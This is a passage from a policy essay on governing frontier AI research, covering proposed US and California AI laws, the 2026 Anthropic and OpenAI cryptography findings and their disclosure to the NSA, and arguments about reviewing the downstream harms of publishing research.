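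The main criticism of the SAFE AI Act is delay. The Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders almost immediately, but most of the other measures would take 18 months to start. In November, METR measured a doubling time of 3.6 months for AI time horizons. At that rate, they would double five times in 18 months, from 27 hours to about 860 hours. A regulator might spend that period preparing limits for models that companies had long since replaced.

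Other legislators want an outright stop. In September, Senator Bernie Sanders unveiled a bill that would permanently ban artificial superintelligence (Barrett, 2026, *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*). On 7 December, California lawmakers introduced a package that includes a temporary moratorium on self-improving AI (KTVU, 2026, *California senators introduce 'landmark' AI bills*). Legislators who ban a technology don't have to choose a safe speed for developing it, but they still have to define what they are banning. If "self-improving" covers any model that helps engineers write code for its successor, most leading laboratories would already be in breach. If it covers only research done entirely without people, a company could keep a few people in the process and continue at nearly the same pace.

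## The 2026 cryptography findings and the decision to publish

Laws on frontier AI cover what a model might do, but a result that researchers obtain with a model can also be dangerous. In late 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI had to decide what to publish about weaknesses their models had found in cryptography, the mathematics that keeps online messages and payments private. The case is a good test of rules on knowledge diffusion because the research itself endangered nobody, and nearly all the possible harm would come from other people learning the results.

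Anthropic published one set of results in full in November. In December the two companies announced that they had other results, but gave almost no details.

### The November papers

Much of the encryption now in use relies on mathematical problems that a large quantum computer could solve. Nobody has built one yet, but governments want to switch beforehand to post-quantum cryptography, which relies on different problems. Two of the main US post-quantum standards, ML-KEM and ML-DSA, use lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. ML-KEM lets two computers agree on a secret key, and ML-DSA produces digital signatures.

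On 30 November Anthropic published four papers on lattice cryptography, produced with an internal model. The most prominent result was a quantum attack on certain structured lattices, the kind that both standards use. Two weeks earlier, Anthropic had shared the work with several members of the Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG), a panel of outside cryptographers. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) came out on the same day as the papers.

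The panel found that the attack does not break either standard. The result is asymptotic, meaning it describes how the computation required for an attack grows as a system gets larger. Even if that amount grows slowly, the attack can still be impractical at the sizes people use. For the smallest versions of the two standards, CIRG estimated that even 2^1000 quantum operations would be far too few to carry out the attack. The standards also gain strength by adding more components of a fixed size, while the new result concerns what happens as each component grows.

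Writing for the security firm Trail of Bits, Ryan (2026) also concluded in *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results* that the findings do not break lattice-based cryptography. The US standards agency, NIST (2026), assessed the results and remained confident in its post-quantum standards. But the panel expects researchers to improve the attack soon, and it is not yet known whether the improvements will make real systems easier to break.

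Some of the results help defenders directly. They strengthen the theoretical case for unstructured lattices, which are less efficient but may give an attacker less to exploit. Anthropic also reported that it had found no better way to attack any mainstream lattice system with an ordinary computer. The panel urged AI companies to share such information, including what they tried, which systems withstood attack and how much effort they spent. A company that published only its successful attacks would leave out evidence people need to choose a replacement.

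### The weaknesses in cryptography now in use

The second set of findings became public in stages. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reported that Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google had been talking privately to the US government since the summer about unexpectedly fast progress on mathematics that could help break encryption. The government asked them to pause this work, partly because intelligence officials feared that China might steal it.

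The request came from the National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks foreign codes and protects the US government's most sensitive networks. Anthropic has held off such work since October and Google since November, according to anonymous sources in *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026), a Reuters report carried by Geo News. Faisal (2026) adds in *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports* that the agency wanted any further research confined to a small team that would coordinate with it.

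On 2 December the NSA told operators of the most sensitive US networks to speed up their move to post-quantum cryptography. *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) reports that three US agencies also announced that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some cryptography in use. The agencies saw no "immediate and widespread threat" and named no algorithms. The next day Ollie Whitehouse, chief technology officer of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, confirmed that the discovery was new, valid and separate from the lattice papers. *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* (Martin, 2026) reports that Whitehouse had learned of it from the Americans through classified channels and referred questions about the secrecy to the NSA.

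Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI then issued a joint statement on 5 December. While testing unreleased models, they had separately found weaknesses in the mathematics behind some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The weaknesses do not affect NIST's post-quantum standards. The companies had promptly told the US government and consulted it closely on "what to disclose and when". They restricted access to the findings and withheld their methods, the names of the algorithms and the exact dates of discovery.

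It is unclear who had the final say. The companies describe a consultation, which suggests they agreed to the secrecy and were not simply ordered to keep it. But VandeHei reports that the NSA issued its warning sooner than the companies expected, so the government controlled at least some of the timing.

In their statement, the companies cite no law that required them to report the findings or keep them secret. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) reports that Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, appealed to the White House Accord when urging companies to act responsibly. Six US companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI, had signed the accord on 29 September. *AISN #83* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) describes its commitments as voluntary, and *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* (Duball) describes it as a plan built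 around independent audits and internal controls.

VandeHei likens the arrangement to a secret regulatory regime. One difference is that a company or its customers can challenge a regulator's order in court, as an Anthropic customer did over the export order in June. If a company quietly agrees to a request, there may be no order to challenge.

Anthropic had shown the November papers to academic cryptographers who could discuss them publicly. The December findings went to government officials instead, and at least one other company received a briefing. Matthew Prince, chief executive of the internet company Cloudflare, confirmed this in a post quoted by Tsai (2026) in *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory*. The security researcher Christopher Soghoian understands that the experts who know the details have promised to keep them secret (Soghoian (2026), in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*).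 Other cryptographers therefore can't check how serious the weaknesses are.

### Coordinated vulnerability disclosure

Computer security has an established way to handle dangerous findings, called coordinated vulnerability disclosure. It usually has five steps:

1. The researcher reports the flaw privately to whoever makes the product.
2. The maker confirms the flaw and works out which versions have it.
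3. They agree on a date for publication, often about 90 days away. If many companies use the same code, a coordinating body may help to contact them.
4. The maker releases a repair, and users install it.
5. The researcher publishes the details, so that others can check the repair and avoid the same mistake.

Without a deadline, a maker could leave the flaw in place indefinitely. Many researchers publish when the deadline passes, even if the maker has not finished the fix.

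Anthropic followed a similar procedure earlier in 2026. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes better attacks on HAWK, a proposed digital signature scheme, and on a weakened version of AES, a widely used cipher. Neither finding affected systems in use. Anthropic told HAWK's designers in June and coordinated the announcement with them, according to Qtonic Quantum's newsletter. The designers withdrew the scheme within 17 hours of publication, although it had survived two rounds of expert review.

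Coordination was easy because HAWK had a known group of designers and was not yet a standard. A method that much of the internet already uses has no single owner who can withdraw it. A flaw in its mathematics is also harder to repair than a software bug, which a programmer can often fix by changing a few lines of code. If the underlying mathematical problem turns out to be easier than expected, even perfectly written software that relies on it is insecure, and its users have to move to a different method.

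Moving to post-quantum cryptography takes years. Standards bodies have to approve a new method, manufacturers have to build it into their products, and the computers at both ends of a connection have to support it. *Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography Standards* (Moody, Perlner and colleagues, 2026) sets out NIST's plan for this change. Britain wants its highest-priority systems to switch by the end of 2030. That is about four years after the December announcement, or roughly 16 times the usual 90-day disclosure period.

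Even a completed switch cannot protect old messages that others have already copied, because no update can change those copies. The NSA warns that adversaries are already collecting encrypted information to read later.

| | HAWK attack | Lattice papers | Weaknesses in current cryptography |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who heard before the public | The scheme's designers | Several outside cryptographers | The US government, then some allies and companies |
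| Notice before the announcement | At least four weeks | Two weeks | Not disclosed |
| Systems in use | Not affected | No practical attack | Affected, with no immediate threat to the public |
| What the public received | The finding | The full papers | Confirmation that weaknesses exist |
| Date for full publication | July 2026 | November 2026 | None announced |

The lack of a date is the largest departure from normal practice. The companies could justify a long delay by pointing to the time users need to switch, but without a date, outsiders can't tell whether the delay is still meant to allow for repairs.

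### Whether existing rules required a review

None of the usual kinds of research review would clearly have required outsiders to examine these results before publication:

- A US ethics board would have had no reason to review the work, because it involved no human subjects.
- Stanford and the European Union require their reviews only of grant applicants.
- A conference could have asked about responsible disclosure, but only if the companies had submitted a paper.
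- US pathogen policy would not have applied, because the work did not involve a biological agent.
- US export rules exclude published research, although the companies might need a licence to share the withheld methods with foreign nationals.
- A company's safety framework can restrict a model, as when OpenAI initially limited Astra's strongest cyber abilities to trusted testers (Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026)), but it does not settle which mathematical results to publish.
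- Company thresholds for automated research concern research on AI, and each company makes its own rules on publishing.
- The AI laws in California and the European Union do not require developers to submit research results for approval.

The companies still consulted the government, and Anthropic also consulted outside cryptographers about the lattice papers. A less careful company could apparently have posted either set of results without asking anyone.

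### Reasons to withhold and reasons to publish

The main argument for withholding the December findings is that attackers could start work as soon as the companies published a usable method, while many organisations would need years to replace their systems. The lattice papers carried much less of this risk because their attack required far too much computation to be practical.

Secrecy is worth less if others will soon find the same thing, as Shevlane and Dafoe noted. Two companies found weaknesses separately, which is some evidence that others might too. The companies may not have found the same weaknesses, and both used unreleased models that few others could match. But a government with strong mathematicians and plenty of computing power might soon find them too, or might already know. Whitehouse does not expect criminals to be able to exploit the discovery, so the likely attackers are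 states, which are also the most capable of making the discovery themselves.

The argument for publishing at least the algorithms' names is that defenders need to know what to replace first. Prince advised people to assume that both RSA and elliptic-curve cryptography, the two main methods for securing web connections, were affected. Faisal reports that RSA-2048, a common version of RSA, was not broken, so an organisation that follows Prince's advice may spend time on systems that could have waited. Soghoian worries that panic will lead to rushed upgrades, which cost more and can take important systems offline.

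Withholding the names may not have worked anyway, because almost any warning specific enough to help defenders also helps attackers work out where to look. The NSA's guidance told operators to remove several encryption methods, including some that websites commonly use. From this list, the cryptography engineer Filippo Valsorda inferred that someone may have found an attack on widely used elliptic curves that needs no quantum computer. Attackers can draw the same conclusion if he is right, and some defenders will start with the wrong system if he is not.

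Some cryptographers currently welcome public research of this kind. In July, Matthew Green argued that there could be no better time for AI to become good at finding weaknesses, because the world is already choosing new methods (quoted in Willison, 2026). This is a strong argument for publishing work on candidates such as HAWK, which designers can still drop. It applies less well to methods that billions of devices already use, because publication may come years before those methods are replaced.

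The NSA also has a conflict of interest. It has to protect American systems, but it also breaks codes and may benefit if a weakness stays secret. The US government weighs these interests through the Vulnerabilities Equities Process, which Soghoian considers biased. He wants officials to brief independent cryptographers and let them speak, with NIST rather than the NSA representing the government. The briefings would allow outside checks without releasing the method, though each additional person who knows it makes a leak more likely.

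### The NSA's proposed rules

The NSA may soon go beyond making requests. According to Geo News, it is considering security clearances for people in the AI industry who do sensitive cryptography research, and limits on customers' use of AI to find weaknesses. It also wants a "first look" at significant findings. Reuters could not determine whether these would be formal requirements or which agency would enforce them.

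A first look would add the prepublication review that existing rules lack, and that review would focus almost entirely on downstream effects. Requiring clearances would go further by restricting who may do the research at all. The US government has rarely used clearances to restrict theoretical science. Many AI companies employ foreign experts, who might have to leave a project, and one of Reuters' sources said some non-American cryptographers could lose access to their own work.

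Sam Altman of OpenAI thinks the government is right to make these decisions because encryption matters so much to national security. Soghoian expects the effort to fail because foreign companies would continue the research. One source said the pause had already set Anthropic back nearly two months, and that some estimates put Chinese models only 90 days behind American ones. If Chinese developers are working on the same problems, these figures suggest the pause could use up about two-thirds of the American lead in this field.

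The pause may also weaken the defence it is meant to protect. Governments are telling everyone to move quickly to the new standards, and the outside panel expects the known attack on structured lattices to improve. If American companies stop looking for weaknesses in those standards, users may learn of a serious weakness only after they have finished switching.

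## Arguments for and against reviewing downstream effects

In the cryptography case, the companies and officials knew roughly what an attacker could do with the findings. Reviewers of an ordinary AI paper rarely know who will use it or for what. This uncertainty is one of the main arguments for leaving downstream effects out of review. Other arguments concern free speech, blame and the chance that someone else would publish the same work. Supporters of a wider scope point out that nobody can take back published knowledge, and that researchers who each decide alone can together do more harm than any of them intends.

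### Whether reviewers can foresee misuse

Collingridge (1980) described a "dilemma of control" in *The social control of technology*. Early on, people can still control a technology, but they know too little about its harms to justify doing so. By the time the harms are clear, "control has become costly and slow". The Transformer, first presented as a method for machine translation, fits this pattern.

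According to Genus and Stirling, in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, Collingridge wanted society to manage new technologies through decisions it could later correct, for example by keeping several technical options open and not depending on any one of them. He also thought that experience with similar decisions could help people avoid big mistakes, even if they knew little about the new technology itself. His approach supports repeated checks and gradual release. It also gives a reason for caution about publishing methods, because nobody can undo publication.

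In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute asked 169 people about long-term risks, including experts in relevant fields and "superforecasters", people with a strong record of predicting events. By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had known answers, according to the institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*. The institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports that the two groups were about equally accurate overall. But both underestimated AI progress. Superforecasters had given an average probability of 9.7% to the progress that then occurred, and experts 24.6%, according to Longterm Wiki's summary of the institute's figures. Reviewers with the same expectations would probably have underestimated advances in AI capabilities too.

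Forecasters can do better with experimental evidence. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, superforecasters predicted the results of a randomised trial more accurately than specialists in biosecurity or virology. The trial tested whether language models help people with laboratory work. After the forecasters saw the results and each other's estimates, their views on biological risk moved much closer together. A review panel might therefore benefit from including good forecasters as well as specialists. But these studies concerned whole technologies and a single trial, and picking out one dangerous paper is probably harder.

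Institutions can answer the objection that boards lack competence by recruiting specialists, as Stanford did for its ESR, but the specialists may still disagree. The National Academies' *Disseminating In Silico and Computational Biological Research* (2025) records a talk by James Diggans of Twist Bioscience, which makes synthetic DNA. His company and Microsoft had found that AI tools could alter protein sequences enough to get past some screening systems, and they asked reviewers whether it was safe to publish the details. The reviewers' opinions varied widely with their tolerance for risk. The most cautious had the most influence, because the team kept removing information until everyone was satisfied. Nobody could settle the disagreement by experiment, since that would have meant making the proteins to see whether they worked as weapons.

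Nick Sofroniew of EvolutionaryScale, which builds AI models of proteins, told the same workshop that his company's outside experts had agreed fairly easily. The company had asked them to focus on concrete, immediate risks. This instruction probably helped them agree, but partly by setting aside the distant effects that are hardest to judge.

### Academic freedom and prior restraint

Reviewers who weigh the effects of ideas may block findings they dislike. The Good Science Project's *How institutional review boards threaten groundbreaking research in higher ed* describes complaints that some IRBs already react to the possible political implications of research. Marchant and Pope, whom Kaffee and colleagues cite, add that laws against particular lines of research are hard to enforce across borders, soon become outdated and can serve parochial interests.

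In the United States, these concerns are also constitutional. In *The New Censorship* (2004), the legal scholar Philip Hamburger argues that IRB approval amounts to licensing speech, which the First Amendment generally forbids. In *Constitutional Analysis of Research Ethics Review Laws* (2015), Chen accepts ethics review but would limit it to protecting participants, because boards with wide discretion can restrain speech based on its content.

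A court may soon consider a version of this argument. Idil Issak, a doctoral student at the University of Tennessee, wanted to interview Ethiopian domestic workers in the United Arab Emirates. According to The College Fix's *Student sues after U. Tennessee rejects research due to ‘cultural appropriateness’* (2026), Issak alleges that the university's IRB repeatedly demanded changes, including letters on whether the project was culturally appropriate. Her lawsuit is due for trial in May 2027. The university argued in its *Reply in Support of Defendants Motion to Dismiss* (2025) that the review requirement is aimed at a project's risks and purpose, not at speech. That defence would be much weaker for a board that objected to a paper because of what its readers might learn.

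Secrecy imposed by the government would face an even higher barrier. In *Governing AI R&D*, Mark and Scher (2025) consider classifying dangerous AI research sound policy, but they expect courts to treat a ban on publishing it as a "classic prior restraint". Courts presume that such bans are unconstitutional, so the government must show that publication would cause "direct, immediate, and irreparable" damage. It failed to do so in 1971, when it tried to stop *The New York Times* from publishing the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War. In 1979 it persuaded a district court to block an article in the magazine *The Progressive* on how a hydrogen bomb works, but it dropped the case after a newspaper published similar information. The bomb's power was already proven, so Mark and Scher doubt that a speculative risk from AI would meet the standard.

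A licensing system for releasing AI models might survive a legal challenge more easily. Mark and Scher think it would need clear standards, prompt decisions and access to the courts, and that the government would have to justify each refusal.

The First Amendment mainly limits the government. Restrictions that private bodies place on speech usually don't raise a constitutional question, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Freedom of Speech* (2024). A journal, a private foundation or an AI company can therefore refuse to publish or fund something that the state could not ban. The law is less settled on how far the government can make its grants depend on a review of the results.

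The constitutional objection is strong against a compulsory licence to publish ideas but weak against private review. Private reviewers can also damage academic freedom, but a scientist can go to another journal or funder. An advisory panel like the ESR poses even less danger.

### Blame, and the rival who would publish anyway

One could argue that the law should punish whoever uses a better training method to run a scam or build a weapon, rather than the person who published it. This works well if the police can catch the culprit and the damage is limited, but badly if the harm is so large that punishment comes too late.

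Research can also lead to harm without a culprit. In *Information Hazards* (2011), the philosopher Nick Bostrom describes a "development hazard", in which progress in a field creates new capabilities that lead to harm, whether or not anyone is already an enemy. Capability advancement is a hazard of this kind. Bostrom's main example is nuclear physics. Many physicists entered the field for the joy of discovery, and their work contributed to the deaths of perhaps 200,000 people in Hiroshima and Nagasaki. Bostrom thinks early researchers may have had an excuse for not expecting this, but that scientists who know the history do not. The people who made the bomb possible could still share responsibility for those deaths, even though President Truman was responsible for using it.

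Researchers often say that another team would soon publish the same thing. Shevlane and Dafoe think researchers should leave this argument out of the decision to publish, even if it is true. They suggest asking instead, "what decision would I want rolled out across the whole field?"

Suppose ten teams are ready to publish the same method, and its publication would cause one expected death. Each team thinks there is a 99% chance that another would publish anyway, so it attributes only 0.01 of a death to its own decision. Together the ten teams count 0.1 of a death, leaving 0.9 that no team counts. If they all followed Shevlane and Dafoe's rule, each would consider the whole death.

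The rule's weakness is that a team can't make its rivals follow it. If a careful team doesn't publish but its rivals do, it loses the credit without preventing anything. The rule is therefore more useful to a funder or a group of journals, which can apply one policy to many teams, than to a researcher acting alone.

### Benefits, harms and knowledge nobody can recall

If reviewers count the benefits of knowledge but not its harms, as the Common Rule directs ethics boards to do, they will approve some projects that do more harm than good. A defender of the rule could answer that the benefits of research are usually so much larger than the harms that counting the harms would change few decisions. Bostrom partly agrees. He thinks the best response to an information hazard is often to ignore it, and that society may invest too little in knowledge even after allowing for the harm. But even if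 research is beneficial in general, the purpose of review is to find the projects that are exceptions.

Publication is permanent, which strengthens the case for caution. Reviewers who wrongly delay a paper can approve it later, but they can't undo the publication of a paper they wrongly approved. Delay can also do permanent harm, because patients may die before a result that could have helped them is published.

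Secrecy may not work either. Bostrom distinguishes a data hazard, such as the genetic sequence of a deadly virus, from an idea hazard, in which the general idea is dangerous even without the details. Withholding a model's code leaves the idea in circulation, and knowing that something is possible may be enough for a skilled team to reproduce it. Secrecy also creates an attention hazard, because people can infer from an attempt to hide something that it is valuable. *Spycatcher*, a rather dull memoir by a British intelligence officer, became a bestseller after the British government tried to ban it.

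Harm may also come from many papers combined. Bostrom points out that someone designing a biological weapon would draw on virology, medicine, genetics and biochemistry, so reviewers might see nothing decisive in any one paper. It may be better to put controls where the knowledge comes together, such as at DNA suppliers or when a company releases a model.

Shevlane and Dafoe propose that reviewers instead judge a whole strand of research and the methods likely to follow from it. Research on image generation later helped people put celebrities' faces into pornographic videos. When OpenAI held back GPT-2, some critics said the model was too hard to control to be useful for disinformation, but further research soon began to remove that limitation. A reviewer who looked only at the weaknesses of one model would have missed both developments.

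### The unilateralist's curse

If several people can each publish the same dangerous finding, it becomes public as soon as one of them decides to publish it. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) shows that this leads people to publish too often, even if they all want only the common good.

In their model, N people separately estimate the value of an action, and each acts if the estimate is positive. If the true value is negative and each person has a chance q of wrongly judging it positive, the chance that at least one of them acts is

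P = 1 − (1 − q)^N.

Suppose the true value is −1 and the errors follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. Each person then has about a 16% chance of wrongly estimating that the value is positive. The chance that someone acts is about 50% with four people and 82% with ten. It rises even though each person is as careful as before, because the most optimistic person decides for everyone.

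One real example is Thomas Austin, who imported a dozen or two rabbits to Australia in 1859. Many other people could have done the same, and the rabbits multiplied and destroyed large areas of farmland. Another is *The Progressive*'s article on the hydrogen bomb, which revealed a secret that, as far as anyone knows, four governments had each chosen to keep.

As remedies, Bostrom and colleagues suggest that people who could act share their reasoning, hold a vote or follow an existing institution's rules. If they can't communicate, each can demand stronger evidence before acting. In one version of the model, the only person able to act should go ahead if they estimate the value to be above zero, but if four people are able to act, each should wait for an estimate above 1.

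A common reply is that history seems to favour people who acted alone. Daniel Ellsberg, for example, leaked the Pentagon Papers although most people with access to them presumably thought it wrong. Bostrom and colleagues concede that their principle might not have improved matters in the past, which the forum post *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* emphasises. But they add that people may remember the successes better than the failures, and that earlier scholars were often too obedient, so the curse partly offset that fault. Modern science rewards people for being first, which makes excessive obedience less likely. Another post, *Rational unilateralists aren't so cursed*, argues that the problem disappears for people who allow properly for their own fallibility, which may be difficult for AI companies that profit from releasing a product.

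The curse can also work in reverse. If five reviewers can each block a paper whose true value is +1, and they make the same errors as before, there is a 58% chance that at least one of them wrongly blocks it. At the National Academies' workshop, Diggans described a similar problem, in which the most cautious reviewers decided what came out. A panel that votes would avoid both problems better than one where any member can veto.

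### Whether publication helps attackers or defenders

Even if reviewers can foresee an attack, publication may also help people prevent it. Shevlane and Dafoe compare how much publication helps attackers with how much it helps defenders. Publication adds little to an attack if the attackers could have discovered the knowledge themselves or lack the skill to use it. It matters most to people between these extremes, in what Shevlane and Dafoe call a "Goldilocks zone" of capability. A scientific insight helps skilled teams that narrowly missed it, code helps people who couldn't have written it, and published model weights help those who couldn't afford the training.

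How well defenders do depends on whether a good defence exists and how hard it is to put in place. They usually do well with software, because millions of computers can install a fix automatically. A software flaw is also easier to find than a scientific discovery, so attackers may already know about it.

In other fields, publication can do much less to help defenders. In 2003 a researcher showed how to make a master key for a building from one of its ordinary keys. The only complete remedy was to replace each building's entire lock system. Publishing how to enrich uranium in the 1960s would have been worse still, because knowing how to build a centrifuge doesn't help people protect themselves from nuclear weapons.

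Shevlane and Dafoe think AI is often closer to locks than to software, because its misuse tends to exploit ordinary social habits. In one case, criminals used AI to imitate a chief executive's voice on the telephone. People recognise each other by voice, and no software update can change that habit. A detector might help, but someone would have to run it on private calls and deal with false alarms, and attackers could practise evading it if it were public. The defenders are also often large technology companies, which are among the most likely to make the discovery even if nobody publishes it.

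A 2020 analysis tentatively concludes that publishing AI research makes misuse worse in a significant fraction of cases, and does so more often than publishing computer security research. The analysis covers only deliberate misuse. It leaves out the wider benefits of open science and harms such as unemployment, so publication could still be right when it helps attackers more than defenders. The older reasoning from computer security may also still hold for research on AI that finds and repairs software flaws.

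### An illustrative calculation

A simple formula shows how much these disagreements matter:

attributable harm = p × H × (1 − c).

Here p is the chance that someone misuses a piece of research, H is the harm if they do, and c is the chance that the same harm would have happened anyway. The figures in the next two examples are invented.

A drug trial has 200 volunteers, each with a 1 in 10,000 chance of a fatal reaction. The expected harm is 0.02 deaths, and c is zero because nobody would have had the reaction without the trial. A paper on a new AI method has no participants, so conducting the research carries no such risk, but someone might use the method in an attack that kills 10,000 people. The table gives the expected deaths attributable to the paper.

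| Chance of misuse (p) | c = 50% | c = 90% | c = 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.005 | 0.001 | 0.0001 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.01 |
| 1 in 100 | 50 | 10 | 1 |

An ethics board would review the trial but never see the paper, even though the paper is more dangerous in five of the nine cases. However, the largest figure in the table is 500,000 times the smallest, so the calculation doesn't help reviewers if they can't tell where in the table a paper belongs.

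It helps if reviewers can narrow down p. If p is 1 in 100, the paper is at least 50 times as dangerous as the trial for every value of c in the table. If p is 1 in 1,000,000, the paper is always safer than the trial. The answer depends on c only in the middle row, where the paper is more dangerous unless c is above 98%. Reviewers could therefore be useful by identifying the clearly dangerous papers and letting the clearly harmless ones through.

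The benefit to defenders can outweigh the harm from publication. Suppose there is already a 1 in 1,000 chance of a similar attack from another source, or 10 expected deaths. If the paper leads to a defence that prevents 2% of that harm, and there is a 50% chance that defenders would have found it anyway, publication prevents 0.1 expected deaths (10 × 0.02 × 0.5), which equals the harm in the middle row of the table. A defence as good as a software repair might prevent half the harm, or 2.5 expected deaths, while a weak one that prevents 0.2% of the harm would prevent 0.01. In the middle row, reviewers may learn more by asking how good the defence would be than by refining p.

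Real forecasts offer a rough check on these numbers. *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 general forecasters about the risk of a human-caused epidemic that kills 100,000 people. The median expert put the annual risk at 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if language models gained several abilities, such as matching a top team of virologists at solving laboratory problems. That increase of 1.2 percentage points means 1,200 more expected deaths a year. One paper's share would be 0.12 deaths a year, or six times the harm from the trial, if it accounted for a ten-thousandth of the increase, but only 0.0012 if it accounted for a millionth. The experts' forecast does not help reviewers choose between those fractions.

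The formula is less suited to research that advances capabilities. If a rival is certain to publish the same method later, c is 100% and the attributable harm is zero, so a better measure is how much sooner the method makes new abilities available. On the experts' figures, a method that brought all those abilities forward by one day would cause about three extra deaths (1,200 / 365). It would also bring forward any medicines that the same models help to discover, which might save many more lives. Reviewers of a general training method would have to compare these two large and uncertain effects, and a panel reading one paper is unlikely to do that well.

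### Who should review

Funders can act before the work begins, when it is easiest to change. In 2024 the non-profit Nuclear Threat Initiative launched the Bio Funders Compact to encourage governments, foundations and investors to check biological projects for safety and security risks before funding them. Funders also see whole research programmes, so they can judge a line of research more easily than conference reviewers can. But they have no control over companies that pay for their own research.

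Journal editors see a study's actual results. In 2003 a group of scientific journals agreed to screen papers for information that is especially easy to misuse, after publication of two studies that some people thought could help make biological weapons. Bostrom and colleagues think the agreement may have reduced the unilateralist's curse. Screening works less well if researchers post their papers online first. Anthony Gitter of the University of Wisconsin–Madison told the National Academies' workshop that many developers of biological AI tools don't care about journal publication and "have completely sidestepped this entire process".

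AI companies know most about their own models and can limit access to them. EvolutionaryScale removed millions of viral sequences from the training data for its ESM-3 model, even though this made the model worse at some tasks, including ones useful for studying viruses. Jaime Yassif of the Nuclear Threat Initiative proposes opening low-risk tools to everyone and setting stricter conditions for access to dangerous ones. Yassif thinks governments would have to help pay for such a system, because universities and small firms couldn't afford it. Companies also gain from judging their own products to be safe. Bostrom similarly says that scholars tend to favour their own fields, and he considers bringing in outsiders as one answer.

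Only the state can compel a company that doesn't want a review. Mark and Scher use the Atomic Energy Act as a model. Under that act, some nuclear research is secret from the moment someone produces it. A similar law could cover privately funded AI research, but Congress would have to pass it, and Mark and Scher warn that ordinary rule-making may be too slow for AI. Officials also have their own interests. Bostrom quotes the physicist Arthur Kantrowitz, who observed that access to secrets is the main source of power for many insiders. If the officials who decide what to classify gain influence from each new secret, someone outside their agency needs the authority to review their decisions.
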